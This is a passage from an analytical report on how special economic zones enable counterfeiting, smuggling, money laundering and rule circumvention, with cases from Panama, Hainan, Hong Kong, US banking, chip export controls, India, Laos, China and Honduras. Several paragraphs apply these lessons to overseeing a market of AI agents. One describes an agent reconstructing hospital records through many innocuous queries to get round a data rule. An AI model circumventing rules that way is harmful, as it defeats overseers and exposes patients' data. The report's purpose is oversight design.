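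ln(value of fake exports) = a + b × (zones) + controls + year effects + error

The study controls for total exports, income per head, corruption and bureaucracy. On average, each additional zone was associated with a 5.9 per cent higher value of counterfeit exports. A 1 per cent increase in the number of firms in zones was associated with 0.29 per cent more counterfeit exports, and a 1 per cent increase in zone employment with 0.21 per cent more.

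Nobody can count the fakes that get through, so the researchers estimated them from customs seizures in 99 economies, using more than 100,000 records a year. The records list the country each shipment came from, which may have made the fakes or only passed them on, but they do not link seizures to zones. The zone figures come from a separate academic database that covers only zones where firms process imported materials. It leaves out free ports and transit zones, although these are well suited to relabelling.

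The study shows that zones and counterfeit exports are correlated, even after accounting for a country's total exports and corruption, but it can't show that opening a zone would increase counterfeit exports. A country with cheap factories, busy container ports and many small exporters would probably have more zones and more counterfeiters, even if no fakes entered a zone. Customs officers elsewhere may also inspect shipments from such a country more closely, and so find more counterfeits.

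The 2018 model uses a single figure for each country's zones and doesn't control for lasting differences between countries. A stronger design would follow the same countries as they opened or closed zones, as the better studies of growth do when they compare places before and after a zone opened.

People who knew the study well described its result differently. At a Washington briefing recorded in the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Free-Trade Zones* (2018), one OECD official called it a correlation and another called it a "statistical, proven link". Clay Fuller, a political scientist who had collected his own data on zones, called it preliminary evidence, which seems the fairest description. He also complained that he could not find a credible count of active zones in the United States, and his best guess was between 176 and 250.

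The follow-up report on why countries export fakes used a similar approach for 164 economies, but measured counterfeits as a share of each country's exports. The share was twice as high in economies with the 20 biggest zones as in those with none. The predicted share was 3.5 per cent where bribes were very common and 0.7 per cent where bribery never occurred. The link between zones and fakes was strongest in countries with high corruption and weak enforcement. OECD/EUIPO conclude that no single factor explains why a country becomes a centre of counterfeiting.

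Their most useful finding for designing a border is that counterfeits were more common where shipping was cheap, infrastructure was good and customs formalities were quick, and less common where consignments could be tracked and traced. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that a government can limit counterfeits without slowing trade through a zone, since it can track a container without stopping it.

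The newest official estimate of the global trade in fakes is 467 billion dollars for 2021, or 2.3 per cent of world trade, according to the OECD's *The real cost of counterfeits is higher than you think* (2025). The estimate for 2013 was 461 billion dollars, or 2.5 per cent. Both figures cover fakes sent by any route, so they don't show how much went through zones.

### Colón

The Colón Free Zone in Panama combines most of these weaknesses. Panama founded it in 1948 at the Caribbean end of the canal. Its merchants import clothes, shoes, electronics and perfume, much of it from Asia, and sell them on across Latin America. Most of this is presumably honest, ordinary wholesale trade.

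It also suits people who need to turn dollars into another currency without using a bank. A Colombian trafficker may have dollars from cocaine sales in the United States but need pesos at home. A broker gives the trafficker pesos for the dollars and uses the dollars to pay a merchant in Colón for a shipment of shoes. A Colombian shopkeeper receives the shoes and pays the broker in pesos. No money has crossed the Colombian border. The merchant in Colón may not know where the dollars came from, or may choose not to ask.

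Global Trade Review describes a 2010 case in which traffickers with ties to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah used commodity trading networks in Asia to move more than $15 million a month in drug money through businesses in Colón.

Colombia tried to protect itself by imposing an extra tariff on imported clothes and shoes, with a higher rate on the cheapest goods. It argued that importers were declaring artificially low prices in order to launder money. Panama challenged the tariff at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2016 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the tariff could help combat money laundering, but found that Colombia had not shown it to be necessary. Colombia was left with some of the harm from a zone that it had no power to inspect or reform.

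### Hainan in 1984 and now

In 1983, Beijing allowed Hainan, then still part of Guangdong province, to approve its own imports of scarce consumer goods on the condition that the goods stayed on the island. China tightly restricted car imports at the time, so a car that an islander could import legally was worth far more on the mainland.

Investigators later reported that between January 1984 and March 1985, Hainan's officials had approved imports of 89,000 motor vehicles, 2.86 million television sets, 252,000 video recorders and 122,000 motorcycles. The island had about 6 million people, so this was nearly one television for every two residents. Companies and government departments paid with about US$570 million in illegally bought foreign currency and resold many of the goods on the mainland at a large profit. Lei Yu, the head of the island's administration, saw the trade as a quick way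 to raise money for development. Beijing removed him from office in 1985.

The Hainan case is stronger evidence of a haven than the counterfeit figures. The counterfeits might have reached their buyers by another route without the zones, but mainland dealers could hardly have obtained tens of thousands of cars without Hainan's import privilege. The usual calculation about the chance of being caught also did not apply, because many of the officials who should have stopped the goods were profiting from them.

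Since December 2025, goods bound for the mainland have had to clear customs at the second line. The customs service in Haikou, the island's capital, answers to the national administration in Beijing, not the province, so its officers have less to gain from the island's trade than Lei's officials did.

Freight across the second line was light at first. *Hainan's special customs operations start strong as trade and sales surge* (Chen, 2025) reports that in the opening days, 360 million yuan of zero-tariff goods entered from abroad, while only 14.7 million yuan of goods benefiting from the new rules left for the mainland. Inspectors can check so small a flow closely, but this will become harder as trade grows, particularly with the shorter declarations now in use.

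More goods may be leaving Hainan in luggage. Travellers to the mainland have a yearly duty-free allowance, and smugglers recruit them to use it on goods for resale. The traveller, ticket and receipt are genuine, and only the purpose of the purchase is false. Duty-free sales reached 4.53 billion yuan in January 2026, up 44.8 per cent on a year earlier, according to CGTN (2026). Xinhua's *China's Hainan reports surging imported zero-tariff goods* (2026) puts the island's zero-tariff imports in the first month of the new system at 750 million yuan, about a sixth of that amount. Haikou Customs has set up a joint rapid-response scheme with duty-free shops and passenger transport companies, partly to catch smugglers.

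Money moves through Hainan on an even larger scale. Companies use the island's special free trade accounts for cross-border payments, and these accounts had handled more than 600 billion yuan by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *Hainan FTP delivers robust results of island-wide customs regime in H1*. If anyone is using false invoices in Hainan, it would probably be easier to detect by checking these accounts than by inspecting warehouses.

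A search found no smuggling figures for Hainan in 2026, so it is too early to say whether the second line works. Seizure figures alone wouldn't show whether it does, because a low number could mean little smuggling or little inspection. It would be more informative to compare the island's imports with what its residents, visitors and factories could plausibly use. In 1984 that comparison would have exposed the trade in televisions without any cargo inspections.

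### Transparency rules on paper

The OECD responded to its findings by adopting a Recommendation on transparency in free trade zones in October 2019. It asks governments to let customs officers inspect goods in a zone at any time, to keep out people convicted of economic crimes, and to find out who owns the goods. It also asks governments to encourage zones to follow a voluntary code of conduct, and to check shipments more strictly if they come from zones that don't. Stricter checks would raise the chance of catching a smuggler even where the zone's own government does nothing.

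All 38 OECD members and the EU have signed up. China, Panama and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, have not signed up, so Hainan, Colón and Dubai's zones are not covered.

OECD (2025), the first review of whether governments follow the Recommendation, relies on their own answers to a questionnaire. Only 20 of the 39 signatories replied, and eight of those said they had no zones of the relevant kind. Switzerland was one of the eight, although the Geneva free port is well known for storing art and other valuables. The Recommendation's definition of a free trade zone excludes customs warehouses. The table gives the answers of the remaining 12.

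| Measure | Signatories reporting it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Customs can inspect goods in the zone at any time | 12 |
| Authorities supervise the perimeter, entrances and exits | 10 |
| Some new step to improve monitoring in the past five years | 7 |
| Law bars people convicted of economic crimes | 6 |
| Firms must be physically in the zone and disclose their clients | 6 |
| Zones follow the code of conduct | 6 |
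| Government has encouraged zones to adopt the code | 4 |

The OECD's conclusion that respondents have largely implemented the Recommendation is generous. The legal powers at the top of the table were in place before 2019, so they didn't result from the Recommendation, and having a power to inspect doesn't show how often officers use it. The measures that would do most against shell firms are among the least common. Some governments had reasons for a low score. The United Kingdom's zones were new, for example, and the United States said it relied on existing laws.

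Independent certification, in which outside auditors check a zone against the code, would be better evidence than a questionnaire. By May 2025 the auditors had certified only one zone, in Barcelona, where they found no breaches. Two zones in Costa Rica were preparing for the same audit.

Under one provision, a firm whose client in the zone is acting for someone else should tell the authorities who that person is. Eight of the 12 signatories said that they require this. The provision applies almost word for word to a bounded agent economy, because every AI agent in it acts for someone else. An overseer who could see only the agents would know little about who was behind them, like a customs officer with only a list of shell firms.

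## How do firms use a zone to get round rules that still bind them?

A firm circumvents an outside rule when it uses a zone to avoid it, even though lawmakers meant the rule to stay in force. Smuggling depends on a lie, such as a false invoice or a false claim that a container left the country, but circumvention often doesn't require one. The outside rule loses its effect even though the firm's paperwork may be entirely in order.

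The difference matters because inspectors can catch a lie but can do little about a lawful detour, which carries no penalty. In practice the two overlap, since a lawful detour can end in a false declaration. The best statistical evidence is about detours of that kind.

### Detours in trade, ownership and address

Sending goods through a third place makes it harder for customs at the destination to establish where they came from or what they are worth. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine worth 100 dollars to a middleman in a free port for 60, and the middleman sells it for 62 to an importer that the manufacturer also owns. At a 20 per cent tariff, the importer pays 12.40 dollars in duty instead of 20. The invoice is genuine, since the importer did pay 62. Customs officers can object only if they can show that the companies are related and the price is artificial, but the middleman's books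 are in another jurisdiction.

Some governments reserve their best terms for foreign investors, so a domestic company may send money to a subsidiary abroad and bring it back as foreign investment, which economists call round-tripping. If foreign-owned firms pay 15 per cent tax and domestic ones 30, a factory that earns 1 million dollars a year saves 150,000 by acquiring a foreign parent, far more than a shell company costs to run. China gave firms a similar motive. In *Pure Exporter Subsidies*, Defever and Riaño list foreign affiliates among the exporters that could claim a wide range of subsidies. Round-tripping brings in no new capital but still counts as foreign investment in the statistics, so it could inflate any estimate of a zone's success that relies on them, including Wang's for Chinese municipalities.

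A firm can also register in a zone for the address and tax rate while its staff and customers stay where the stricter rules apply. American banks did this on a large scale in the 1970s. According to *International Banking Facilities* (Chrystal, 1984), many of their branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands amounted to a nameplate and a telephone and existed almost solely to avoid US banking rules.

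### Why goods for China went through Hong Kong

Between 1996 and 2001, an average of 23 per cent of a product's exports to mainland China went through Hong Kong. Hong Kong is a separate customs area and not strictly a zone, but like one it was a lightly taxed stop on the way to a protected market. Stopping there saved traders no tax legally, because China charged the same tariff on goods from Hong Kong as on goods that arrived directly. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), asked whether some traders were evading the tariff.

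Nobody records evasion, so they looked for signs of it in the choice of route. For about 4,600 products a year, from 29 exporting countries, they calculated

share routed = exports via Hong Kong / (exports via Hong Kong + direct exports)

and compared it with the Chinese tariff on each product.

Fisman and colleagues set out the reasoning in a longer version of the paper from 2007. The saving is again tV, the tariff rate times the value of the goods. Against that stand a fixed cost C, a cost that takes a fraction γ of the saving, and a further cost η that differs from trader to trader. The detour pays when

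η ≤ (1 − γ)tV − C

For a shipment worth 100,000 dollars, with C at 3,000 dollars and γ at 0.4, a 10 per cent tariff makes the detour worthwhile for traders whose own extra cost is at most 3,000 dollars. At 20 per cent, that limit rises to 9,000 dollars, so more traders go through Hong Kong. If evasion is part of the explanation, the share of trade routed through Hong Kong should therefore rise with the tariff.

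Among similar products in the same year, the share routed through Hong Kong was 0.29 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of tariff. The average tariff was about 19 per cent, which accounts for 19 × 0.29 = 5.5 of the 23 percentage points routed that way. Fisman and colleagues conclude that evasion explains almost a quarter of the trade through Hong Kong.

The evidence for the link is stronger than the evidence for the figure of a quarter. Following the same products over time removes lasting differences between them, and it lowers the estimated effect to 0.11 using yearly changes and 0.17 comparing 1996 with 2001. The same arithmetic then gives 9 and 14 per cent of the trade. A version that allows the effect to weaken at high tariffs would give nearly half.

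Firms also had legitimate reasons to ship through Hong Kong. A large port can combine small shipments cheaply, and its merchants know how to judge quality and find buyers. But cheap transport would explain why routing through Hong Kong rose with the tariff only if shipment sizes also varied with tariffs. When Fisman and colleagues controlled for each industry's share of total trade, a rough stand-in for shipment size, the estimate stayed at 0.29. The merchants' expertise should matter much less for standardised goods than for varied ones, yet routing rose with the tariff for both. The estimate was lower for standardised goods, 0.17 against 0.28, but the difference could be due to chance.

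The most convincing test compared products with many and few legal exemptions from tariffs. Some products entered China almost entirely duty-free, so traders had little to evade, and the share routed did not rise with the official tariff. For products with few exemptions, the share rose by 0.44 points for each point of tariff. An earlier draft, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, also checked Singapore, where traders had less scope for evasion, and reported no correlation between tariffs and routing.

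Traders shipped goods through Hong Kong openly. Fisman and colleagues relied on Hong Kong's export records and did not question the honesty of its customs service. Traders evaded the duty at the mainland border, which had to be corruptible for the detour to be worthwhile. The researchers could not observe how traders avoided paying, but they cite a 1997 report from the US agriculture department on "unofficial channels" for fresh fruit. Bringing a 40-foot container from Hong Kong to a city in the Pearl River Delta through these channels cost 4,000 to 6,000 dollars, usually much less than the official route.

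The study shows which route traders chose, but this doesn't quite prove that Hong Kong was a haven, because the study doesn't show how much duty they would have paid if Hong Kong had been closed to them. Some would presumably have found a corruptible officer at another port.

For an agent economy, the method may be more useful than the result. An overseer could list the kinds of task that companies send into the agent market and check whether they send a larger share of those that face stricter outside rules. Exempt tasks would serve as the control, like the duty-free products. The overseer would need only totals, not the contents of any transaction.

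### When a zone stops requiring exports

Many governments use an export share requirement to protect the domestic market from a zone. A firm gets the zone's benefits only if it exports more than a set share of its output. In China, according to Defever and Riaño, firms that exported over 70 per cent of their production paid no local income tax and a reduced rate of corporate tax. A factory that made 1,000 shirts and sold 310 of them at home would have lost both benefits, so the last few shirts sold at home could cost it far more than they earned. To avoid this, it could turn away domestic customers or split into two companies, one that exports everything and one that sells at home.

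*Subsidies with Export Share Requirements in China* (Defever and Riaño, 2016) uses a two-country trade model to show that a subsidy that requires firms to export a certain share of their output raises exports more than an equivalent subsidy without that requirement. World Trade Organization rules prohibit such requirements, and China appears to have reduced their use. *Gone for good?* (Defever and Riaño, 2015) reports that the proportion of Chinese exporters that sold nothing at home fell from 25.7 per cent in 2002 to 11.1 per cent in 2013. In the paper's model, a 6.9 per cent cut in the subsidy rate would explain the fall and raise China's welfare by 1.76 per cent. But this assumes that subsidies were the cause, and some exporters may have started selling at home because Chinese customers had become richer.

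The Dominican Republic provides more direct evidence, because it removed its export requirement for different products at different times. Defever, Reyes and colleagues (2018), in *Special Economic Zones and WTO Compliance*, followed the change in customs records from 2006 to 2014. Zones became more attractive to exporters, but neither the country's exports nor the zones' share of them changed significantly. In a summary of an earlier version, Defever and colleagues explain that the requirement had never constrained many exporters. After its removal, firms that sold mainly to Dominican customers found it profitable to join a zone.

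These newcomers broke no rule, since the government had repealed the requirement. Their arrival shows that it had been keeping out firms that wanted the zone's terms while selling to the domestic market. Their move probably cost the treasury some tax and brought no measurable rise in exports. But firms that sell domestically make a zone less isolated from the rest of the economy.

### A zone drawn in the accounts

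In December 1981 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, allowed banks in the United States to open International Banking Facilities, where they could take deposits from foreigners and lend to them without following some of the domestic rules. Officials had studied earlier versions of the idea under the name "free-trade banking zone". *Activities of International Banking Facilities* (Key, 1982) describes a facility as a set of accounts that a bank kept apart from the rest of its books. The zone therefore had no territory, and a bank did not have to set up a separate institution to use it.

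The rules made domestic deposits expensive. Banks had to keep part of their deposits as reserves that earned no interest, pay for deposit insurance and observe ceilings on the interest they offered. If a bank pays 10 per cent on a deposit of 100 dollars and has to leave 5 dollars idle, it must earn 10.5 per cent on the other 95 to cover the interest. A bank could avoid that cost by taking deposits through a branch in the Cayman Islands, even if people in New York did all the branch's work. GAO's *International Banking Facilities Have Improved The Competitive Position Of Banks* (1984), a report by the US government's audit office, documents the resulting growth in offshore banking. Between the end of 1974 and September 1981, the foreign dollar assets of US banks' branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama grew from 31.5 billion to 152.7 billion dollars.

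The Federal Reserve wanted to bring this business back to the United States, but it feared "leakage" of reserve-free money into the domestic economy, so it set five rules to keep the two sets of books separate.

| Rule for a facility | Leak it addressed |
|---|---|
| Deal only with foreign residents, other facilities and the parent bank | Americans moving their own deposits into it |
| Hold deposits from non-bank customers for at least two business days | Companies using it as a current account |
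| Accept no transaction under 100,000 dollars from non-bank customers, with minor exceptions | Everyday payments |
| Issue no negotiable certificates | Foreign customers reselling their deposits to Americans |
| Serve non-bank customers' business outside the United States only | Cheap funding for domestic activity |

The parent bank could borrow from its own facility, but had to hold reserves against the money, as it did when it borrowed from a foreign branch. The reserve requirement worked like the duty at a zone's second line.

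The last rule in the table was probably the hardest to enforce, because no one can tell from a dollar what its owner will use it for. Federal Reserve staff worried about a version of the round trip in which an American company's foreign subsidiary would open an account and the parent would treat the balance as its own cash. They first suggested barring majority-owned foreign subsidiaries of American companies, but the Federal Reserve settled for a written assurance that these customers would use the money abroad. Still, a bank that broke the rules faced a substantial penalty. It would become subject to ordinary reserve requirements or lose its facility, according to the regulation's text on BankersOnline.

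Key reports that the larger facilities held 39 billion dollars in assets after a week and 133 billion by July 1982. By August 1983 there were 471 facilities, which together held about 200 billion dollars. Chrystal concludes that they grew almost entirely by drawing business from elsewhere, and GAO found no effect on the worldwide volume of international banking. Within two months US-chartered banks had moved about 25 billion dollars of loans and other claims on foreigners out of their overseas branches, mostly those in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands.

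This zone was meant to displace existing business, which would be a poor result in a factory zone. The displacement created few jobs, as Federal Reserve staff had predicted, because Americans were already running the Caribbean branches from offices in the United States.

Banks also moved some business into the facilities from the ordinary books of their offices in the United States. By late January 1982 they had moved about 34 billion dollars in claims on foreigners, 85 per cent of it from American branches of foreign banks, but only about 6 billion dollars in deposits and other liabilities. Because reserve requirements apply to deposits, not loans, these transfers directly removed little money from the domestic rule's coverage.

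The separation seems to have held. Key and Terrell (1988), in *International Banking Facilities*, concluded that the facilities had caused no problem for monetary policy or bank supervision. The paper was the Federal Reserve's account of its own scheme, and a lack of reported problems is weaker evidence than an audit of where the money went. Still, the rules had by then lasted through more than six years of heavy use. They also did little to deter honest business, since officers at two-thirds of the banks that GAO interviewed said the restrictions had little if any effect on them.

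One likely but less reassuring reason for this success is that Americans who wanted to avoid the domestic rules could keep using the Caribbean. Chrystal reports that US residents' share of the Caribbean branches' liabilities rose from less than half in mid-1981 to about 70 per cent by the end of 1982. Part of that rise came from foreign customers leaving, which would have raised the Americans' share even without new American deposits. Still, the customers with the most to gain from crossing the new boundary had an easier way to avoid the rules.

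The boundary also had advantages that an agent economy might lack. Its gatekeepers were a few hundred banks that the authorities already supervised, and the larger facilities reported every week. The designers of an agent market could copy the separate ledger, the restricted list of customers and the charge on money passing into the ordinary economy. A high minimum transaction size would be much harder to copy, because making small, frequent deals is a large part of an agent's purpose.

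### Renting chips instead of importing them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them in another country, which closed one obvious way round the restrictions.

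A company in China can get computing power without owning chips by renting time on them in a data centre in a third country. It sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets the results back, so no chip enters China or changes hands. The data centre need not be in a special economic zone, but it serves the same purpose as one by offering computing power that the rule on chip exports was supposed to keep out of reach.

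US regulators approached the problem in steps. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule requiring certain licence applicants to list their remote users in China and several other countries. In May its guidance on the 2023 requirement let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the guidance did not define the term.

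A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with remote access directly. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count as well.

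"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing capacity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 16,000 units, so the threshold is around 750 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by putting 700 chips in each of two linked buildings. It also covers changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese company without a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

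Companies can probably still get round the rule in some ways. A Chinese company could rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected operators, although scattered chips are much less useful for training one large model. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, which resembles the banks' separate books. The rule also depends on exporters knowing who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and shell firms can hide that as easily here as in a free trade zone. Morrison Foerster call the agency's statements about past rentals "contestable", so lawyers may still argue over whether those customers broke the old rule or only got round it.

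Agents deal largely in services, so rules written for things could fail in an agent economy in the same way. If a law forbade a hospital to move patient records into an agent market, an agent inside the market could still send thousands of questions to the hospital's system and piece the records together from the answers. The information would then enter the market without any files being moved. To prevent that, the law would have to limit what agents can learn about patients by any route, and an overseer would have to look at the whole series of questions, since each one might be harmless on its own.

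## Who controls a zone once it exists, and can the government take it back?

Inspections, better records and broader rules can make a zone harder to abuse, but only if a government is willing and still able to impose them. Some governments lose the will because their own officials or allies profit from the zone. Others have made promises to investors that make any change of rules very expensive. China closed thousands of zones in about a year, at a moderate cost to the firms inside them. Honduras repealed the law behind its self-governing zones in 2022, yet the best known of them, Próspera, still operates, and its developer is claiming $1.63 billion from the state.

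### Rents or reform

A zone is captured when the businesses its authority should govern, or the officials who run it, control its rules or benefits. In *The Political Economy of Special Economic Zones* (2017), the economist Lotta Moberg argues that a zone can serve politicians well even if it does little for the economy. Zone status brings exemptions, and an exemption is worth more to a firm if its competitors don't have one. Economists call the extra profit from such a privilege a rent. Politicians who decide where zones go and which firms may enter can distribute rents among regions and supporters.

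Zones can also reduce the pressure on a government to reform the whole economy. Suppose tariffs cost exporters 100 million dollars a year and bring protected domestic producers 80 million. If both sides lobby in proportion to what they have at stake, the exporters should eventually win lower tariffs for everyone. Suppose the government then opens a duty-free zone, and the exporters who bear 60 million of the cost move in. They now have little reason to keep lobbying. The exporters still outside have 40 million at stake against the producers' 80 million, so the tariffs remain.

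The opposing argument comes from studies of China's move away from central planning. *Reform without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 2000) analysed the dual-track approach, in which the state kept the old plan running and let a market grow beside it. Under this approach, a steelworks might still have to deliver 100 tonnes to state buyers at 500 yuan a tonne, but could sell anything extra at the market price of 900 yuan. If extra steel costs 700 yuan a tonne to make, selling 30 more tonnes earns a profit of 6,000 yuan. The state buyers lose nothing, so they have no reason to block the change. If the works later produces 1,000 tonnes, the planned deliveries are a tenth of its output, and abolishing them will upset few people.

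A zone does something similar by limiting reform to one territory. New firms there get new rules, while older firms elsewhere keep their protection. Those who gain from the reform then have money and a reason to defend it, and regions without a zone start asking for one.

Both arguments begin with a government that exempts some firms from its rules and keeps those rules for everyone else, but they differ over what happens next. Firms inside a zone may prefer that few others get the exemption, so the outcome depends largely on whether those left out are strong enough to obtain the same terms.

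China's government extended policies similar to those of its special economic zones to 14 coastal cities within about four years, and to three river deltas a year later, according to a Cato Unbound debate. Local governments kept part of the revenue they raised, which gave provincial leaders an interest in winning zones, and those leaders had a voice in the Communist Party. But China's rulers already wanted to open the economy, so the zones may have been the means of a reform that would have come anyway. In the same debate, Sarah Moser, who studies new cities, calls the use of China as a model cherry-picking. She adds that many of the newer autonomous zones elsewhere are not accountable to any public.

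Evidence from Mauritius partly supports both sides. The economist Dani Rodrik has pointed out that its export zone regime, which began in 1970, created jobs mainly for women without taking protection away from established factories and their male workers. This is an example of the dual track, but the country kept high trade barriers into the 1990s and merged the export regime into its general business law only in 2006. Wider reform did follow, but anyone judging the scheme after 15 years would probably have agreed with Moberg.

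### Land in India

Indian zones created a different kind of rent. State governments used compulsory purchase to take farmland at farm prices and passed it to private developers. From 2007 the rules required a developer to use only half of a zone for production, which left the rest for housing, offices and hotels. A developer could therefore profit from the land even if few factories opened there.

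In *Dispossession without Development* (2018), the sociologist Michael Levien studied a village that lost land to Mahindra World City, a private zone outside Jaipur. The state offered farmers small developed plots next to the zone, about a quarter the size of the land they had given up. As prices rose, these plots gave many families a stake in the project and weakened opposition to it. But better-connected villagers and brokers made most of the money. Poorer and lower-caste families often sold early and cheaply, and the zone offered villagers few good jobs.

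The zone did create a constituency, as the dual-track argument predicts, but its members wanted higher land prices and had no particular interest in better rules for Indian business. This evidence comes from one village, though Levien's explanation fits a national pattern. India's Comptroller and Auditor General reported in 2014 that authorities in six states had removed 5,402 hectares from zones, about 14 per cent of the land they had designated. In several cases the land went to commercial uses, although the state had taken much of it for a public purpose.

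Where farmers had no such stake, some resisted. In March 2007 police killed 14 people at Nandigram in West Bengal, where villagers were fighting plans for a chemicals zone. The state government dropped the project. Within weeks the national government limited zones to 5,000 hectares and told states to stop using compulsory purchase for them. The parties that had governed West Bengal for 34 years lost the next state election, in part because of conflicts over land. Indian voters could still stop a zone, but much more easily before construction than after.

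### A private operator in Laos

The Golden Triangle zone lies on the Mekong in northern Laos, where the country meets Thailand and Myanmar. In 2007 the Lao government granted a 99-year concession there to Kings Romans, a company run by the Chinese businessman Zhao Wei. The concession covers about 10,000 hectares, of which 3,000 form the duty-free zone. Kings Romans holds 80 per cent of the venture and the government holds 20 per cent. The company built a casino, hotels, roads and much of the town around them.

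In January 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zhao and his associates, accusing them of trafficking drugs, people and wildlife and of laundering money through the casino. Zhao denied the accusations, and sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction. But later events in the zone did little to weaken the accusations. Online fraud operations moved in, many targeting people in China. In August 2024 the authorities ordered these operations to leave, and Lao police working with Chinese officers detained 771 people.

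The Lao state never gave up its legal authority over the Golden Triangle zone, but it lacked people there who did not depend on the company. It may also have lacked a motive to intervene, since it was a shareholder. The crackdown came when China, a much more powerful neighbour, wanted one. Fraud compounds also flourished in Myanmar and Cambodia, so much of this crime would probably have taken place without the zone. The case is therefore better evidence that a government can lose control of a zone than that zones create crime by giving it a haven.

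An agent market could put its operator in a similar position. If one company wrote the rules, admitted the participants and held the only complete records, a government that suspected it of tolerating fraud would have to ask the company for the evidence. Owning a stake in the company would not help the government much, and could make officials more reluctant to ask.

### How China closed 4,813 zones

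China has carried out by far the largest cancellation of zones. By 2003 it had 6,866 development zones, with a planned area of 38,600 square kilometres. City, county and even township governments had created most of them without approval from Beijing. Many were little more than fenced farmland that local officials had taken in the hope of attracting investors. The central government ordered a clean-up in July 2003 because it was worried about the loss of farmland. By August 2004 the authorities had cancelled 4,813 zones, or 70 per cent, and cut the planned area by nearly two-thirds.

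When a zone was cancelled, its firms lost benefits such as favourable tax treatment and cheap land, but they kept their factories open under ordinary rules.

In *Spatial Misallocation Evaluating Place-Based Policies Using a Natural Experiment in China*, Chen, Lu and colleagues used the closures to estimate how much the zones had helped these firms. With a difference-in-differences analysis, they found that losing zone policies reduced firms' total factor productivity, the output they get from a given amount of labour and capital, by 6.5 per cent on average.

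The loss was 9.62 per cent within 500 kilometres of China's three major seaports, which would leave the factory with about 904 units. Closure had no significant effect farther away. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to market access and the benefits firms gain from being near others in the same industry. They conclude that China may have wasted resources by using zones to encourage development inland.

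An earlier study of Chinese villages by Lu, Wang and Zhu found that zones with poor transport and market access grew about as much as well-connected ones. Both results can be true, since cheap land and tax breaks can attract factories to a remote place without making the factories more productive. If so, those zones were the least valuable, and closing them would do the least harm.

These estimates probably overstate the national loss, for two reasons. Officials did not choose zones for closure at random, and if firms in the weaker zones were already falling behind, some of the 6.5 per cent would have happened anyway. Firms outside the closed zones may also have picked up business from those inside, which would inflate the estimate. But the estimates measure productivity, so they leave out jobs that disappeared and investments that firms abandoned.

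Beijing could close zones quickly because it had authority over the governments that had created them. It controlled the careers of provincial leaders, who controlled those of the officials below them. It had also made no promises to the tenants of zones it had never approved. The closures did not deter investors for long, and the provincial zones that China founded in 2006 attracted capital quickly. China kept using zones after the clean-up, but the central government had regained control over who could create them.

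### How Honduras bound its successors

Honduras first tried to create self-governing zones in 2011, inspired by economist Paul Romer's proposal for "charter cities", new cities with imported institutions. Romer withdrew in September 2012. According to Cato Unbound, the government had never legally created the transparency commission he was to serve on, and an official agency had signed a memorandum with a private developer. In October 2012, the Supreme Court struck down the law authorizing the zones.

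In December 2012 Congress removed the four constitutional judges who had opposed the law. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a history written from the critics' side, calls this a technical coup. Congress amended the constitution again in January 2013 and later that year passed a new law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). The reconstituted court upheld the new law in 2014.

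Honduras Próspera, an investors' company, obtained a ZEDE on the Caribbean island of Roatán in 2017 and later expanded to the mainland port of La Ceiba. Its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's main legal submission against the state, describes two lines of business: developing and selling land, and charging a fee to provide government to the zone's residents, which the company calls "governance-as-a-service". The company helped design the regulations it would be paid to administer, and their quality would affect the value of its land. The memorial stresses that the ZEDE remained part of the Honduran state, under a supervisory committee and a state official called the technical secretary. Tercera Información replies that the president appointed loyalists to that committee.

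Investors in a decades-long project had good reason to fear that a later government would change the terms, so Honduras promised them stability in several ways. The ZEDE law let investors keep their rights for a transition period of at least ten years if Congress repealed it. A treaty with Kuwait guaranteed the ZEDE rules to Kuwaiti investors for 50 years. The ZEDE law and Honduras's trade agreement with the United States (CAFTA-DR) both contain a "most favoured nation" clause, which promises to treat investors as well as those from other countries. Honduras Próspera therefore claims the same 50 years, although its investors came mostly from outside Kuwait.

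The company and the zones gained more protection in 2021. In March the company and the state signed a separate legal stability agreement. In May, according to Tercera Información, Congress widened the tax exemptions, and in June the Supreme Court set up a special jurisdiction for the zones, modeled on English common law. The company and the state amended the stability agreement on 18 November, ten days before Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned against the ZEDEs, won the election.

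Honduras's Congress voted unanimously in April 2022 to repeal the ZEDE law. It also began to remove the zones from the constitution, but such an amendment needs approval in two successive annual sessions, and Congress never held the second vote. The Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional on 20 September 2024. Sarmiento (2026) explains in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* that a majority of the judges found that the zones violated unamendable articles of the constitution on territory, justice and economic planning. The judges also made the decision retroactive, so in Honduran law the ZEDEs had never validly existed.

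### The case for each side

Honduras Próspera and two related companies filed their claim in December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank arbitration body. They argue that Honduras invited them in, guaranteed stable rules and then broke that guarantee. CAFTA-DR entitles investors to "fair and equitable treatment", which the companies say protects expectations that a government deliberately created. They also allege breaches of the most favoured nation clause, the stability agreement and the zone's charter.

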